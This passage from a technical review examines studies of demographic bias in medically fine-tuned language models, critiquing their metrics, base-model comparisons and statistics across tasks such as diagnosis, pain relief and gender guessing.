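The next table converts these figures to show how often each model favoured female names after each kind of diagnosis. For example, if a model was correct on 99 percent of male-only diagnoses, it favoured female names after the other 1 percent.

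| Model | After female-only diagnoses | After male-only diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| A model with perfect associations | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | 13% | 19% |
| BioMistral DARE 7B | 13% | 19% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 80% | 97% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 23% | 46% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0% | 1% |
| Asclepius 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Meditron 7B | 26% | 26% |

A model that ignored the diagnosis would have the same figure in both columns, and these models come close to that or do worse. Llama 3 Instruct and OpenBioLLM favoured female names more often after diagnoses that only men can have. Of the 13 models, only Mistral Instruct v0.3 (63 versus 47 percent) and Llama 2 Chat 13B (94 versus 86 percent) favoured female names more often after diagnoses that only women can have.

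A model can clearly link ovarian cancer to women and still give an answer that the test counts as wrong. This happens if, for example, female names get 30 percent of the probability after most diagnoses and 45 percent after "ovarian cancer", because male names are still more likely.

Zhang and colleagues write that the imbalance between the two kinds of diagnosis is even more severe in the medical models than in their base models, but their figures give little support for this. BioMistral's results are identical to Mistral's, and Asclepius differs from Llama 2 Chat by one percentage point. Meditron and OpenBioLLM are less imbalanced than the models the researchers compared them with.

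### Sex and ethnicity in OpenBioLLM

Almost all of OpenBioLLM's higher score comes from ethnicity. For sex alone, it scores 0.19 and Llama 3 Instruct scores 0.17, equivalent to splits of 59.5–40.5 and 58.5–41.5. For ethnicity, the scores are 0.45 and 0.19. If a model favoured one of the four ethnic groups and treated the other three alike, a score of 0.19 would give the favoured group 34.5 percent of the probability and a score of 0.45 would give it 47.5 percent, compared with an even share of 25 percent. AssocMAD does not measure the direction of a bias, so it cannot show which groups' names OpenBioLLM favours.

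The steady score for sex is misleading for the same reason. Llama 3 Instruct favoured female names after most of the sex-specific diagnoses, while OpenBioLLM favoured male names after 77 percent of the female-only diagnoses and 54 percent of the male-only ones. If the models also differ in this way on the other 91,000 diagnoses, the score for sex barely changed despite a substantial shift from female to male names.

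### How much of the score is a preference for names

Preferences for certain names regardless of diagnosis seem to account for a large part of several AssocMAD scores, because the metric does not correct for them. Llama 2 Chat 7B and the medical model Asclepius both score 0.39 for sex, equivalent to a split of about 70 to 30. Both favour male names even after diagnoses that only women can have, so most of that 0.39 probably reflects a general preference for male names.

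The direction of the preference also varies in a way that medical stereotypes would not explain. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat favours male names after nearly every sex-specific diagnosis, while the 13-billion-parameter version favours female names after most of them. If the preference came from learned associations between sex and illness, two sizes of the same model family would be unlikely to show opposite preferences.

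Individual names can also have large effects. Llama 2 Chat 7B scored 0.55 with two names per group, and adding one more name to each group raised its score to 0.87. A few of the eight added names must have a large share of the probability, so a different list of popular names might have produced quite a different score.

The levels of the catalogue offer another way to separate shared preferences from links to particular diseases. To score a chapter, the researchers add up each group's associations over all of its codes. Take a chapter with two codes, and two groups of patients. If a model favours group A by 3 to 1 after one code and group B by 3 to 1 after the other, each code scores 0.5, but the totals are equal and the chapter scores 0. If the model favours group A by 3 to 1 both times, the totals are 6 and 2, and the chapter scores 0.5 as well. Leanings that vary from disease to disease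 cancel out, while those that most diseases share survive. (A chapter average can even exceed the average for single codes, as it does for Asclepius, because every chapter counts equally however many codes it has.)

Mistral Instruct v0.1's score drops from 0.55 on single codes to 0.15 on chapters, so most of its leanings vary between diseases. These varying leanings may reflect real associations or just the catalogue's wording of each diagnosis. BioMistral's score drops almost as far, from 0.57 to 0.18. Medical training seems not to have changed either the shared or the varying leanings much.

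The scores for OpenBioLLM and Llama 3 Instruct barely drop from single codes to chapters, and the gap between the two models is 0.20 on both. The bias that sets OpenBioLLM apart must therefore extend across whole chapters of diseases. Different chapters could still favour different ethnic groups, but a simpler explanation is that OpenBioLLM assigns a higher probability to some groups' names whatever the disease. If so, the largest increase in CLIMB mostly does not reflect links between groups and particular diagnoses.

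The wording of the prompt may add to the problem. Many diseases are named after a doctor who described them, usually a man, so a model could complete "is related to the name:" with that doctor's name. Medical training might make this more likely, which would change the score without changing how the model links diseases to patients.

### Guessing gender from French social histories

The French study by Ngo and colleagues, published in March 2026, used no names and instead had nine models guess patients' gender from social histories rewritten to be gender-neutral. Of 1,700 histories from a university hospital, the researchers kept the 958 that included an occupation and at least three social details. They turned each one into a list of entries such as "living with others: yes", and gave every occupation in both its masculine and feminine forms. The models answered on a seven-point scale from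 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning "uncertain".

The bias score is the root mean square distance from 4:

score = ± √(average of (guess − 4)²)

The score is positive if the guesses lean male on average and negative if they lean female, so it ranges from −3 to 3. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65. The three medical models, all with 70 billion weights or more, leaned the same way as their general-purpose counterparts, and the researchers describe the medical models' bias as slightly higher. Scores varied by less than 0.01 across three runs, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the difference.

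However, a higher score does not necessarily mean a stronger lean towards men. A model that guessed "male" for 51 of 100 patients and "female" for 49, with full confidence each time, would score 3, because every guess is 3 points from the middle and the average is just above 4. A model that called every patient male would get the same score. Medical training could therefore raise the score just by making a model's guesses more confident.

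The models' willingness to guess a patient's gender depends heavily on the prompt. The main prompt told them to play a French doctor and determine the gender. In a side test, the researchers told one Llama and one Qwen model to ignore linguistic signs of gender. Qwen then answered "uncertain" every time, and Llama refused to answer in about 80 percent of cases. The researchers had also chosen the main prompt's format because it was stable with the general models, and Jeong and colleagues found with medical questions that a prompt suited to one side of a comparison can distort the result.

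The study used odds ratios to measure how strongly patient details were linked to the models' guesses. An odds ratio of 2 between "retired" and "male" means that the odds of a male guess are twice as high for retired patients as for other patients. Across models, that ratio ranged from 1.31 to 2.95. Being a student was linked to female guesses, with ratios above 5.84. The link between being a "worker" (manual or other) and male guesses varied most, with ratios from 1.36 to 17.64.

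On 100 of the records, Med42 had stronger links between occupation and gender than Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenBioLLM had weaker ones. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect depends on the data used for adaptation. Because Llama 3.3 is the wrong baseline for both models, the comparison does not show whether medical training strengthened or weakened the links in either. But if both came from Llama 3 70B, as the researchers report, the difference between them must have arisen in their later training. That training included preference data as well as medical instructions for both models. The evidence is weak because odds ratios from 100 records are imprecise and the researchers tested each model's links separately, not the differences between models.

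HuatuoGPT's comparison is more closely matched because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is a model of the same generation, although HuatuoGPT may have started from the raw version rather than the Instruct version.

Nine students and other young adults at a French university also guessed the patients' gender on the same 100 records. Five relied on stereotypes and four mostly gave neutral answers. Those who guessed linked workers to men and homemakers to women, as most of the models did. Some of these guesses reflect real patterns of employment, but the score counts every departure from "uncertain" as bias, even when the guess is reasonable. The test shows that medically adapted models still have ordinary social stereotypes about work, drinking and smoking. It contains no diagnoses, however, and a model with all of these stereotypes could still link diseases to men and women accurately.

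### Newer tests of medical models

Researchers published several more tests in 2025 and 2026, and most found bias in medical models without isolating its source. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of trustworthiness in healthcare, includes a task in which models fill a blank in a sentence that invites a stereotype. The score is the share of answers that use a neutral word such as "they". Medical models consistently scored lower than the others. This is consistent with the French result but similarly ambiguous. Chat training often makes models more likely to use neutral language, and medical training may weaken that tendency without creating any new link between a disease and a sex. The comparison is also between groups of models, so it doesn't show how each medical model differs from its own base.

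*Women do not have heart attacks!* (Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues, 2025) studied seven language models fine-tuned to write clinical cases in French. The models wrote cases for ten disorders, and a program detected each patient's gender from the grammar. Overall, the models produced too many male patients. When the prompt did not specify a gender, they wrote eight times as many heart attack cases about men as about women.

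Men have more heart attacks than women, so some imbalance is accurate, but a ratio of eight to one is large enough to matter if a hospital trains other software on the invented cases. Ducel and colleagues conclude that stating the patient's demographics in the prompt is the fairest approach. Their ratio describes the models after fine-tuning. The same count before fine-tuning would show whether the imbalance came from the clinical cases or was already there.

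The missing base model matters most in Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*. ClinicalBERT is an older, smaller model whose developers continued BERT's training on notes from an American hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from such notes, varied the patient's race and sex, and measured the probability of words that describe behaviour, such as "agitated" or "refused". For some of the words, the measure was

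log p(word given the group) − log p(word given "White male")

Each comparison involves a single word, so any general preference for that word cancels out, which avoids the main flaw of AssocMAD. Soetan compared the raw probabilities of another set of words between groups, which has the same advantage.

ClinicalBERT was less likely to predict "requested" and "agreed" for Black patients than for White men. But when Soetan counted words in the hospital's notes, "requesting" appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 tokens for Black patients and 4.49 times for White patients. Of 32 significant differences between groups in the model's predictions, 21 were in the opposite direction to the word counts. Soetan concludes that most of the bias comes from the model and not from the notes.

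That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Soetan did not run the same test on the model ClinicalBERT was built from, so the 21 differences could come from that model's general training. The word counts are also an imperfect guide to what ClinicalBERT could have learned from the notes. They group notes by the patient's race as recorded in the hospital's database, but a model can learn a link to race only from text that mentions or hints at it.

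The audit also has a statistical problem. Soetan lists 17 results as having survived a correction for multiple tests, including two with a p-value of 0.050. A p-value that high would survive the correction only if virtually every test in the set were significant, which suggests that Soetan applied it only to results already chosen for their significance. Because the words describe behaviour, the audit also does not show whether training on hospital notes changed ClinicalBERT's links between diagnoses and demographic groups.

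## Whether clinical answers change with the patient's demographics

A model may link a disease to certain names and still diagnose every patient the same way. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the diagnoses of CLIMB's 13 models change, using the demographic swap test described above. The test measures the change in recall after edits to 199 hospital records of White men.

The researchers prompted each model to act as a clinician and list diagnoses until it was no longer confident. When a model answered in plain words, a program picked the ICD-10-CM code with the most similar description. The researchers averaged recall over the five levels of the ICD-10-CM hierarchy, so a model received partial credit for naming the wrong disease from the right chapter.

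The paper concludes that medically adapted models are more sensitive to a patient's demographics than general models, but it also states that the differences are not statistically significant. It suggests that this may be because the edits changed only a few words in each record. The table shows recall on the original records, in percent, and the change in percentage points after each edit.

| Model | Original recall | Woman | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Medicaid | Medicare |
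|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | 23.16 | −3.53 | −0.24 | +0.07 | +0.36 | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| BioMistral DARE 7B | 20.34 | −4.30 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.46 | +1.61 | +0.27 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 34.25 | −1.05 | −0.61 | −0.46 | −0.56 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 5.15 | −4.90 | −5.11 | −5.11 | −5.10 | +1.09 | +1.48 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 26.54 | −0.36 | +0.25 | −0.45 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.41 |
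| Asclepius 7B | 3.35 | −2.14 | −2.09 | −2.01 | −2.04 | +1.54 | +1.91 |
| Meditron 7B | 1.38 | +0.54 | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.38 | +0.45 | +0.49 |

### Three models near the floor

OpenBioLLM, Asclepius and Meditron could hardly do the task even on the unaltered records. Meditron's recall averaged 1.38 percent over the five levels, so it was at most 6.9 percent even for whole chapters of diseases. This is not surprising, because its developers did not train this version to follow instructions.

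Scores this close to zero produce a floor effect. Meditron's original recall was 1.38, so it cannot lose more than 1.38 points, however biased it is, and measuring the change in points can hide bias. Measuring it in percent can exaggerate bias because the original score is so small. When the patient was changed to a woman, Meditron gained 0.54 points and Llama 2 Chat lost 0.36. These amounts are similar, but the first is 39 percent of Meditron's original recall and the second is 1.4 percent of Llama 2 Chat's.

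OpenBioLLM had the largest drop, losing about 99 percent of its recall when the patient was described as Black, Hispanic or Asian, and 95 percent when the patient was described as a White woman. Because the drop was nearly the same for every group, it suggests that the model stopped producing usable lists of diagnoses. Stereotypes would probably produce a more varied pattern. For instance, a model that associated sickle cell disease with Black patients might find some diagnoses more often and others less often, and its results for Black and Asian patients would differ.

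The insurance results are harder to explain. OpenBioLLM and Asclepius both did better when only the insurance changed, so they did not fail after every edit. Since the two models were trained differently but show the same odd pattern, the cause may be technical, such as a difference in how the researchers formatted or ran the two sets of prompts. Confirming this would require the models' raw answers.

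Separate evidence indicates that OpenBioLLM-8B can fail badly when given a new prompt format. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested 12 open models on 1,000 US medical licensing questions. In one condition, each model had to rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary. OpenBioLLM's accuracy fell from 47 to 10 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. The scoring program could read only 23 percent of its answers. The other 11 models coped with the same instructions.

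Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removed OpenBioLLM's ability to follow instructions. But the 8-billion-parameter version started from a raw model, so it may never have learned to follow them reliably. In either case, changing the format lowered this model's performance far more than any demographic change did for the models that could do CLIMB's task.

### BioMistral and its base model

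CLIMB compares only one medical model that could do the task, BioMistral, with its actual base model, Mistral. Changing the patient to a woman lowered BioMistral's score by 4.30 points and Mistral's by 3.53, a difference of 0.77 points.

Most of that gap comes from the 47 or so records that include a diagnosis only men can have. On these, where some loss is correct, BioMistral lost 4.58 points and Mistral 1.49. On the other records, where the patient's sex should not matter, BioMistral lost 4.23 points and Mistral 3.93, so only 0.30 points might count as added bias.

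Changing the patient's insurance to Medicaid lowered Mistral's recall by 0.61 points and raised BioMistral's by 1.61. This difference of 2.22 points is almost three times the difference for sex. It is hard to see why training on research papers would make a model better at diagnosing patients on Medicaid, so much of this difference is probably noise.

For a rough estimate of the noise, suppose that changing the patient's sex typically moves recall on a single record by 15 points up or down, as could happen if the model finds or misses one or two more diagnoses. With 199 records, the average change has a standard error of 15/√199, or about 1.1 points. The difference between two models' average changes then has a standard error of about 1.5 points if their errors are independent, so a difference of 0.77 points would be well within the range of chance.

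There is better evidence that models in general did worse when the patient was changed to a woman. Recall fell for 11 of the 13 models, and it fell for the same 11 on the records without sex-specific diagnoses. This is less convincing than 11 separate experiments, because every model received the same records. Recall also does not show which diagnoses a model missed. A model that listed fewer diagnoses for women would have lower recall even without linking any particular disease to men.

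CLIMB's diagnosis task gives little support to the claim that medical training makes models more sensitive to demographics. Three of the four medical models were too weak to test, and the fourth behaved much like its base model, though the DARE merge may have hidden a larger effect.

### Pain relief, triage and referral

Bias can affect decisions other than diagnosis. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, tested eight models on treatment and on their attitudes to patients. Five were general models (Llama 2 70B, Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, PaLM-2 and GPT-4), two were medical models (Meditron 70B and Palmyra-Med 20B), and one was a general science model (Galactica 30B).

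The researchers used three sets of short invented cases and varied the patient's race and gender in each.

| Set of cases | What the model decided | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Pain | Whether to give pain medication | Probability of answering "no" |
| Nurse Bias | Whether it agreed with statements such as that the patient was exaggerating the pain | Ratings from 1 to 5 over repeated runs |
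| NEJM Healer | Whether to refer the patient to a specialist or order advanced imaging | Probability of answering "yes" |

Q-Pain has 50 cases, ten for each of five kinds of pain. For Q-Pain and NEJM Healer, Poulain and colleagues first used Welch's ANOVA, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the variation within the groups would explain. They then compared pairs of groups with t-tests. For the ratings in Nurse Bias, they used a chi-squared test, which tests whether how often each answer was given depends on the group.

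The overall test found no significant differences on Q-Pain, but some of the pairwise tests did. Palmyra-Med was more likely to recommend medication for Hispanic women with chronic cancer pain than for White women or for Black, Asian or White men. Meditron was less likely to recommend it for Hispanic women in three of the five kinds of pain, while GPT-4 was more likely to recommend it for Hispanic women with pain after surgery. There were no significant differences on the other two sets of cases, although Palmyra-Med's answers varied most between groups on Nurse Bias. The result closest to significance was a gap between Black women and Hispanic men in referrals to specialists (p = 0.058).

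These pairwise results are weak evidence because there were so many tests. Four racial or ethnic groups and two genders give eight demographic groups, which form 28 pairs. With five kinds of pain and eight models, that makes 1,120 comparisons on Q-Pain. Even if no model were biased, about 56 comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05, and the researchers do not report a correction for multiple comparisons.

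The tests could also miss real bias. Welch's ANOVA treats the groups as separate samples, although every group received the same cases. Suppose a model has a 10 percent probability of refusing medication in one case and an 80 percent probability in another, and both probabilities are 5 points higher when the patient is Black. The increase is the same in both cases, but it is small compared with the 70-point difference between them. A test that compared the two versions of each case would detect the increase more easily.

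The most useful comparison is between Meditron 70B and Llama 2 70B, because Meditron started from the raw version of Llama 2. Poulain and colleagues list Meditron, but not Llama 2, among the models with worrying differences. This hints that medical training made the model more biased. However, they do not specify whether they used the raw or the chat version of Llama 2, so the two models may differ in more than medical training. They did not test the base model of Palmyra-Med.

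Meditron's result also depended on the prompt. The researchers repeated the Q-Pain test with a worked example in the prompt, and again with an example that included an explanation of its answer. They measured bias with the F-statistic from Welch's ANOVA, which is larger when the groups' averages are further apart relative to the variation within them. The F-statistic was often highest when the prompt contained only the question, especially for Meditron. A bare question is difficult for a model without instruction training, so Meditron's apparent bias may partly reflect a poorly suited prompt.

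Prompts with explanations produced the smallest differences between groups on average, although GPT-4 became less fair on chronic cancer pain. These prompts also made the models more willing to give medication. Gemma's average probability of refusing fell below 0.2 percent, which leaves little room for groups to differ, so some of the improvement may be another floor effect.

In this test, recommendations differed far more between models than between patients of different races or genders. PaLM-2 recommended withholding pain medication from over 70 percent of patients after surgery, compared with 2 percent for GPT-4.

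Poulain and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned on medical data are not necessarily better than general ones. Their results support this, since neither medical model was clearly fairer. They also suggest that medical tuning may amplify bias, but the evidence for that is weak. Palmyra-Med favoured Hispanic women, while Meditron disfavoured them. If both models had learned the same prejudice from medical text, they would probably have treated this group similarly.

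### Sexual orientation and religion

Larger tests can detect smaller effects. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, added a sentence such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" to 2,364 medical exam questions and gave them to nine models. They also tested a sentence identifying the patient as heterosexual, a useful control because any extra sentence might distract a model. The table compares two medical models with the most similar general models in the study. Accuracy is in percent, and changes are in percentage points.

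| Model | Original accuracy | "Heterosexual" added | "Homosexual" added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 70B | 84.31 | −1.74 | −2.92 | −1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 77.44 | −2.65 | −7.21 | −4.56 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 57.57 | −1.65 | −2.62 | −0.97 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 64.21 | −1.60 | −2.37 | −0.77 |

After subtracting the effect of the control sentence, OpenBioLLM 70B lost almost four times as much accuracy as Llama 3.1 70B. It answered 77 percent of the original questions correctly, so there is no floor effect. This is some of the better evidence that a medical model can be more sensitive to a patient's identity than a general one. The comparison is close but not exact, because OpenBioLLM 70B was built from Llama 3 Instruct, not Llama 3.1. The smaller medical model lost slightly less than Llama 3.1 8B, which is also not its exact base model.

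When the added sentence described the patient as homosexual and Muslim, OpenBioLLM lost only 2.65 points, the same as for a heterosexual patient with no stated religion. A stable prejudice against gay patients would therefore not fully explain the model's result. It is unclear why mentioning a religion would remove most of the effect. The exact wording of the sentence may affect the model's answers as much as the patient's identity does.

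Testoni and Calixto also measured whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They asked each question ten times and treated a model as confident if it kept choosing the same answer. They then calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). After they added "homosexual", the score got worse by almost the same amount for the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B (32.0 percent) and the general model Llama 3.1 70B (29.3 percent).

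OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a general model, made the clearest stereotyped error. The case described a man from a homeless shelter with liver disease, failing kidneys and a history of injecting drugs. When the patient was heterosexual, the model correctly attributed the kidney failure to his liver disease. When he was homosexual, it confidently diagnosed a kidney disease caused by HIV, although the case did not say that he had HIV. HIV is more common among gay men, so the patient's sexuality was somewhat relevant, but it should not have outweighed the evidence of liver disease. A model can link diagnoses to groups in this way without medical fine-tuning.

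*Robust or Suggestible?* tests whether models' predictions of drug side effects change with details such as a patient's education, housing and religion. It covers Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and ChatGPT-4o but not the base model of Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, so it cannot isolate the effect of medical training.

### How patients describe their illness

Patients also reveal their background in the way they write. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, reworded about 200 patient messages without changing the medical facts. They asked GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a test or other resource. They did not test Palmyra-Med's base model.

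Models sometimes change their advice even when the same message is repeated, so the researchers asked each question three times and counted only the changes beyond that baseline. The table shows the extra changes in advice about managing at home, and how much more often the new advice reduced care. Both are in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Edit to the message | Advice changed | Care reduced |
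|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Colourful language added | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Typing errors added | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces added | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All letters in lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about as often as adding typing errors did. It led to advice to seek less care no more often than lowercasing the whole message did. Most of these figures have margins of error of 2 to 3 points, so the smaller differences between edits could be due to chance. Much of the effect of swapping gender may therefore reflect a general tendency for the advice to change when the message is edited.

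However, the instability affected women more than men. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women, on average. A demographic swap test could miss this problem because the added spaces are unrelated to the patient's gender.

Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender from each message and asked the models to guess it. Palmyra-Med guessed "male" too often, but so did Llama 3 70B, so there is no evidence here that the preference was specific to the medical model. No model guessed correctly more than 60 percent of the time.

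Singh and colleagues made larger changes to the wording. They had a Gemini model retell each of 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice, the voice of someone with money troubles, and a voice that emphasised family, tradition and metaphor. The prompts prohibited explicit demographic labels. In one case, a man with a form of dementia denied hallucinations by saying "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most of the models then diagnosed a different dementia, one that typically causes hallucinations.

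All 12 models did worse when the patient spoke in either of the non-clinical voices, with an average loss of 9.6 points. Of the two medical models, MedGemma 4B lost 13.3 points and OpenBioLLM 8B lost 7.2. The study did not test the exact base of either one. The closest relative it tested for MedGemma was Gemma 3 12B, which lost 8.3 points, and the closest for OpenBioLLM was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 13.1.

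The results do not suggest that OpenBioLLM's medical training made it more robust. It lost fewer points of accuracy than Llama 3.1 8B, but it also started closer to the 25 percent expected from guessing. OpenBioLLM answered 52.2 percent of the clinical versions correctly, 27.2 points above guessing, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.9 percent correctly, 47.9 points above guessing. As a share of those margins, the two losses are almost the same, at 26 and 27 percent.

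Besides differing in style, the non-clinical versions were more than twice as long and usually contained extra details, and the researchers generated them with a more random setting. Singh and colleagues found that neither length nor added medical content explained the loss, but they do not claim that the voice alone caused it. A language model imitated the voices, so they may not resemble how any real group of patients speaks.

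### Accuracy and stability

Weak models tend to change their answers for many reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests six models on medical questions with demographic changes and other edits. The less accurate a model is, the more often it changes its answers, almost without exception.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 31.3% |
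| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The two medical models are at opposite ends of the table, and neither one's exact base model is included. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but there is reason to expect this pattern. A model that has learned the answer gives the right option a much higher probability than the others, so a small edit rarely changes its choice, whereas almost any edit can change the choice of a model that is nearly guessing.

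Medical training could therefore shift a model's instability floor just by making the model better or worse at medicine. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing an adapted model with its base model on questions that both can answer.

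## Demographic patterns in medical text and how a model learns them

The most common explanation for a change in bias after medical training is the training text. Words for sex and race appear close to diagnoses in medical writing, and a model trained to predict the next word learns probabilities that reflect how often each pairing occurs.

A case report typically opens with a line such as "A 38-year-old Black woman presented with a dry cough and swollen lymph nodes." The diagnosis, which might be sarcoidosis, comes several sentences later. Training on this report makes "sarcoidosis" slightly more probable after a description of a Black woman with those symptoms. If the title is "Sarcoidosis in a 38-year-old Black woman", training also makes "Black woman" slightly more probable after a mention of sarcoidosis.

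### From word counts to probabilities

Suppose that a medical corpus always describes patients with a certain disease as members of group A or group B, and that a model gives the word for group A a probability of p. Whenever A is the next word, training raises the model's internal score for A in proportion to 1 − p. Whenever B is the next word, training lowers that score in proportion to p. If p is 60 percent and A is the next word 90 percent of the time, the average push is

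0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30

so p rises. The pushes cancel out only when p reaches 90 percent, the frequency in the text. More generally, if A is the next word in a share f of cases, the average loss is

−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = f. Real patients don't appear anywhere in this formula. The model learns how often authors mention a group next to a disease, which may or may not match how many patients come from that group.

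Now suppose that general text pairs the disease with group A 60 percent of the time and medical text 90 percent of the time, while 75 percent of real patients belong to group A. If the model ends up matching a mixture of the two kinds of text, the result depends on how much of the mixture is medical:

| Medical share of the mixture | Model's probability for group A | Error | AssocMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
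| None | 60% | 15 points too low | 0.20 |
| Half | 75% | None | 0.50 |
| Nine-tenths | 87% | 12 points too high | 0.74 |
| All | 90% | 15 points too high | 0.80 |

The same training can therefore first correct an association and then overstate it. AssocMAD cannot show when this shift happens because it compares the groups with each other, not with real patients. It rises from 0.20 to 0.50 while the model is becoming more accurate.

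The medical share is measured within the text about a given disease, not the whole corpus, so it varies by disease. General text often discusses diabetes, so adding more medical papers might barely change the mixture. A rare disease may appear almost only in medical text, so the same training could push the model's estimate well past the true figure.

Real training also differs from this example in other ways. In continued pretraining, the medical text comes after the general text, which probably gives it more influence than its share of the data would suggest. Developers stop training long before the model matches every frequency in the corpus. Because the model uses the same weights for all diseases, learning about one disease can change its associations for similar ones.

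### Comparing text, models and patients

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested how well word counts predict a model's associations. They counted words in *The Pile* (2021), an 825-gigabyte corpus of English text that includes research papers and abstracts from PubMed. A model pretrained on this corpus has been trained on plenty of medical writing before any medical adaptation.

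Two physicians listed keywords for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. A program then counted how often a disease and a group appeared within 250 tokens of each other. It could not distinguish the meanings of a word, so "white blood cells" near "leukaemia" counted as a mention of White people. The researchers tried software that could tell such uses apart, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size.

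White people had the highest count in the text for 87 of the 89 diseases, and men had a higher count than women for 59. The researchers compared these counts with disease rates from a US government health survey, which covered only 15 of the diseases. Indigenous people often had the highest rate in the survey but one of the lowest counts in the text.

Part of that mismatch arises because the text figures are counts and the survey figures are rates. Words for White people appeared near diabetes 129,358 times and words for Black people 73,293 times, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. In the survey, 8.6 percent of White people and 13.1 percent of Black people had diabetes. But the US has almost five times as many White people as Black people, so White people with diabetes outnumber Black people with diabetes by about 3 to 1. More mentions of White patients are therefore consistent with the patient population,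 but the text still mentions Black patients more than their numbers would suggest.

To probe the models, the researchers filled ten sentence templates with each disease and group, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients". They averaged the models' raw scores over the ten sentences and ranked the groups for each disease. They then compared rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

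Five groups form ten pairs. If two rankings agree on eight of the pairs and disagree on two, τ is 0.6. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

The most direct test used Pythia and Mamba, two families of small general models trained on this corpus alone. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the models' associations align with the counts, but their results are less clear. They call the agreement on the top-ranked racial group "generally poor". The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, whereas in the counts Indigenous people were second from last for 86 diseases. Pacific Islanders came last in both the models' rankings and the counts.

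The models' rankings usually matched the counts better than they matched real disease rates, especially for gender, and their correlation with the real rates was close to zero. For gender, the larger models' rankings matched the counts less closely than the smaller models' did. The match did not improve for diseases that the corpus mentions more often, although one might expect it to if the models were simply learning frequencies.

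These results don't rule out learning from word frequencies, because the probe, like AssocMAD, does not correct for a model's general tendency to assign some words higher probability. Both sizes of Llama 3, before and after chat training, ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases in English and Black people first for all 89 in French. No plausible knowledge about disease would change so completely with the language, so the rankings probably reflect the probabilities the models assign to the group words in general. Those differences in probability could easily hide weaker links to particular diseases.

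The scores for sex have a similar problem. In the survey, men have the higher rate for nine of the 15 diseases. A model that always ranked men first would therefore average (9 − 6)/15 = 0.20, and one that always ranked women first would average −0.20. Both scores appear repeatedly in the results. The best score of any model was 0.33, which corresponds to ranking the sexes correctly for 10 of the 15 diseases.

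### Effects of medical and chat training in Cross-Care

Chen and colleagues also tested models after various kinds of further training. The table shows how many of the 89 diseases each model linked most strongly to each group when prompted in English.

| Model | Further training | Black first | White first | Women first | Men first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | None | 70 | 19 | 53 | 36 |
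| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Chat | 86 | 3 | 70 | 19 |
| Tulu 2 70B | General conversations | 65 | 24 | 67 | 22 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | General conversations and preferences | 54 | 34 | 79 | 10 |
| Meditron 70B | Medical papers | 60 | 29 | 73 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 51 | 38 | 42 | 47 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | Chat | 62 | 27 | 89 | 0 |
| BioMistral 7B | Chat, then medical papers | 74 | 15 | 69 | 20 |

Meditron 70B is Llama-2-70B with further training on medical text. This training reduced the number of diseases for which Black people ranked first from 70 to 60 and raised the number for which women ranked first from 53 to 73. But most of the racial rankings stayed the same. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after training averaged 0.95, which means that about 97.5 percent of pairs of groups kept their order.

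The shift towards women does not seem to be specific to medical text. All three versions of Llama 2 with general chat training moved the same way, to between 67 and 79 diseases. The model learned little from medical papers about which racial groups have higher rates of disease. The correlation with the survey was −0.17 before medical training and −0.14 afterwards.

The apparent effect of medical fine-tuning on BioMistral's gender rankings depends on which base model it is compared with. Chen and colleagues list its base as the raw Mistral 7B, and BioMistral ranks women first for 27 more diseases than that model does. But its true base is Mistral Instruct, and it ranks women first for 20 fewer diseases than Mistral Instruct does. In both comparisons, BioMistral ranks Black people first more often.

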